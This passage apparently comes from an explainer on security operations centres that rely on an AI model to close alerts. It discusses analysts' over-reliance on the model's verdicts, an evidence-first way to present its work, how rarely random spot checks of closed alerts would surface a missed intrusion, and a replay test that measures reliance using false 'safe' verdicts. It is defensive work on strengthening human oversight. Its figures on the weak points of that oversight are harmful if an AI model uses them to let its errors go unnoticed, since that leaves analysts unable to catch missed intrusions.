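A SOC might reduce this problem by changing how it presents the model's work to analysts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI assistance for people checking factual claims. Some forms of assistance helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent on questions the AI got right, and did not significantly change it on questions the AI got wrong. A SOC could try the same approach by showing analysts the relevant log entries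 first, and the model's verdict only after they have given their own.

Spot checks of closed alerts catch fewer mistakes than one might expect. Suppose a model closes 900 alerts a day, three of which are real intrusions. An analyst who rereads 50 at random each day would come across a real one about once every six days, and might not recognise it.

A SOC could measure how much its analysts rely on the AI's verdicts by replaying 40 recorded attacks as alerts, half with a false "safe" verdict from the AI and half with no verdict. If analysts dismissed 12 of the 20 alerts with a verdict and four of the 20 without one, the false verdict would have tripled the dismissal rate at that SOC, regardless of where the published claim came from.
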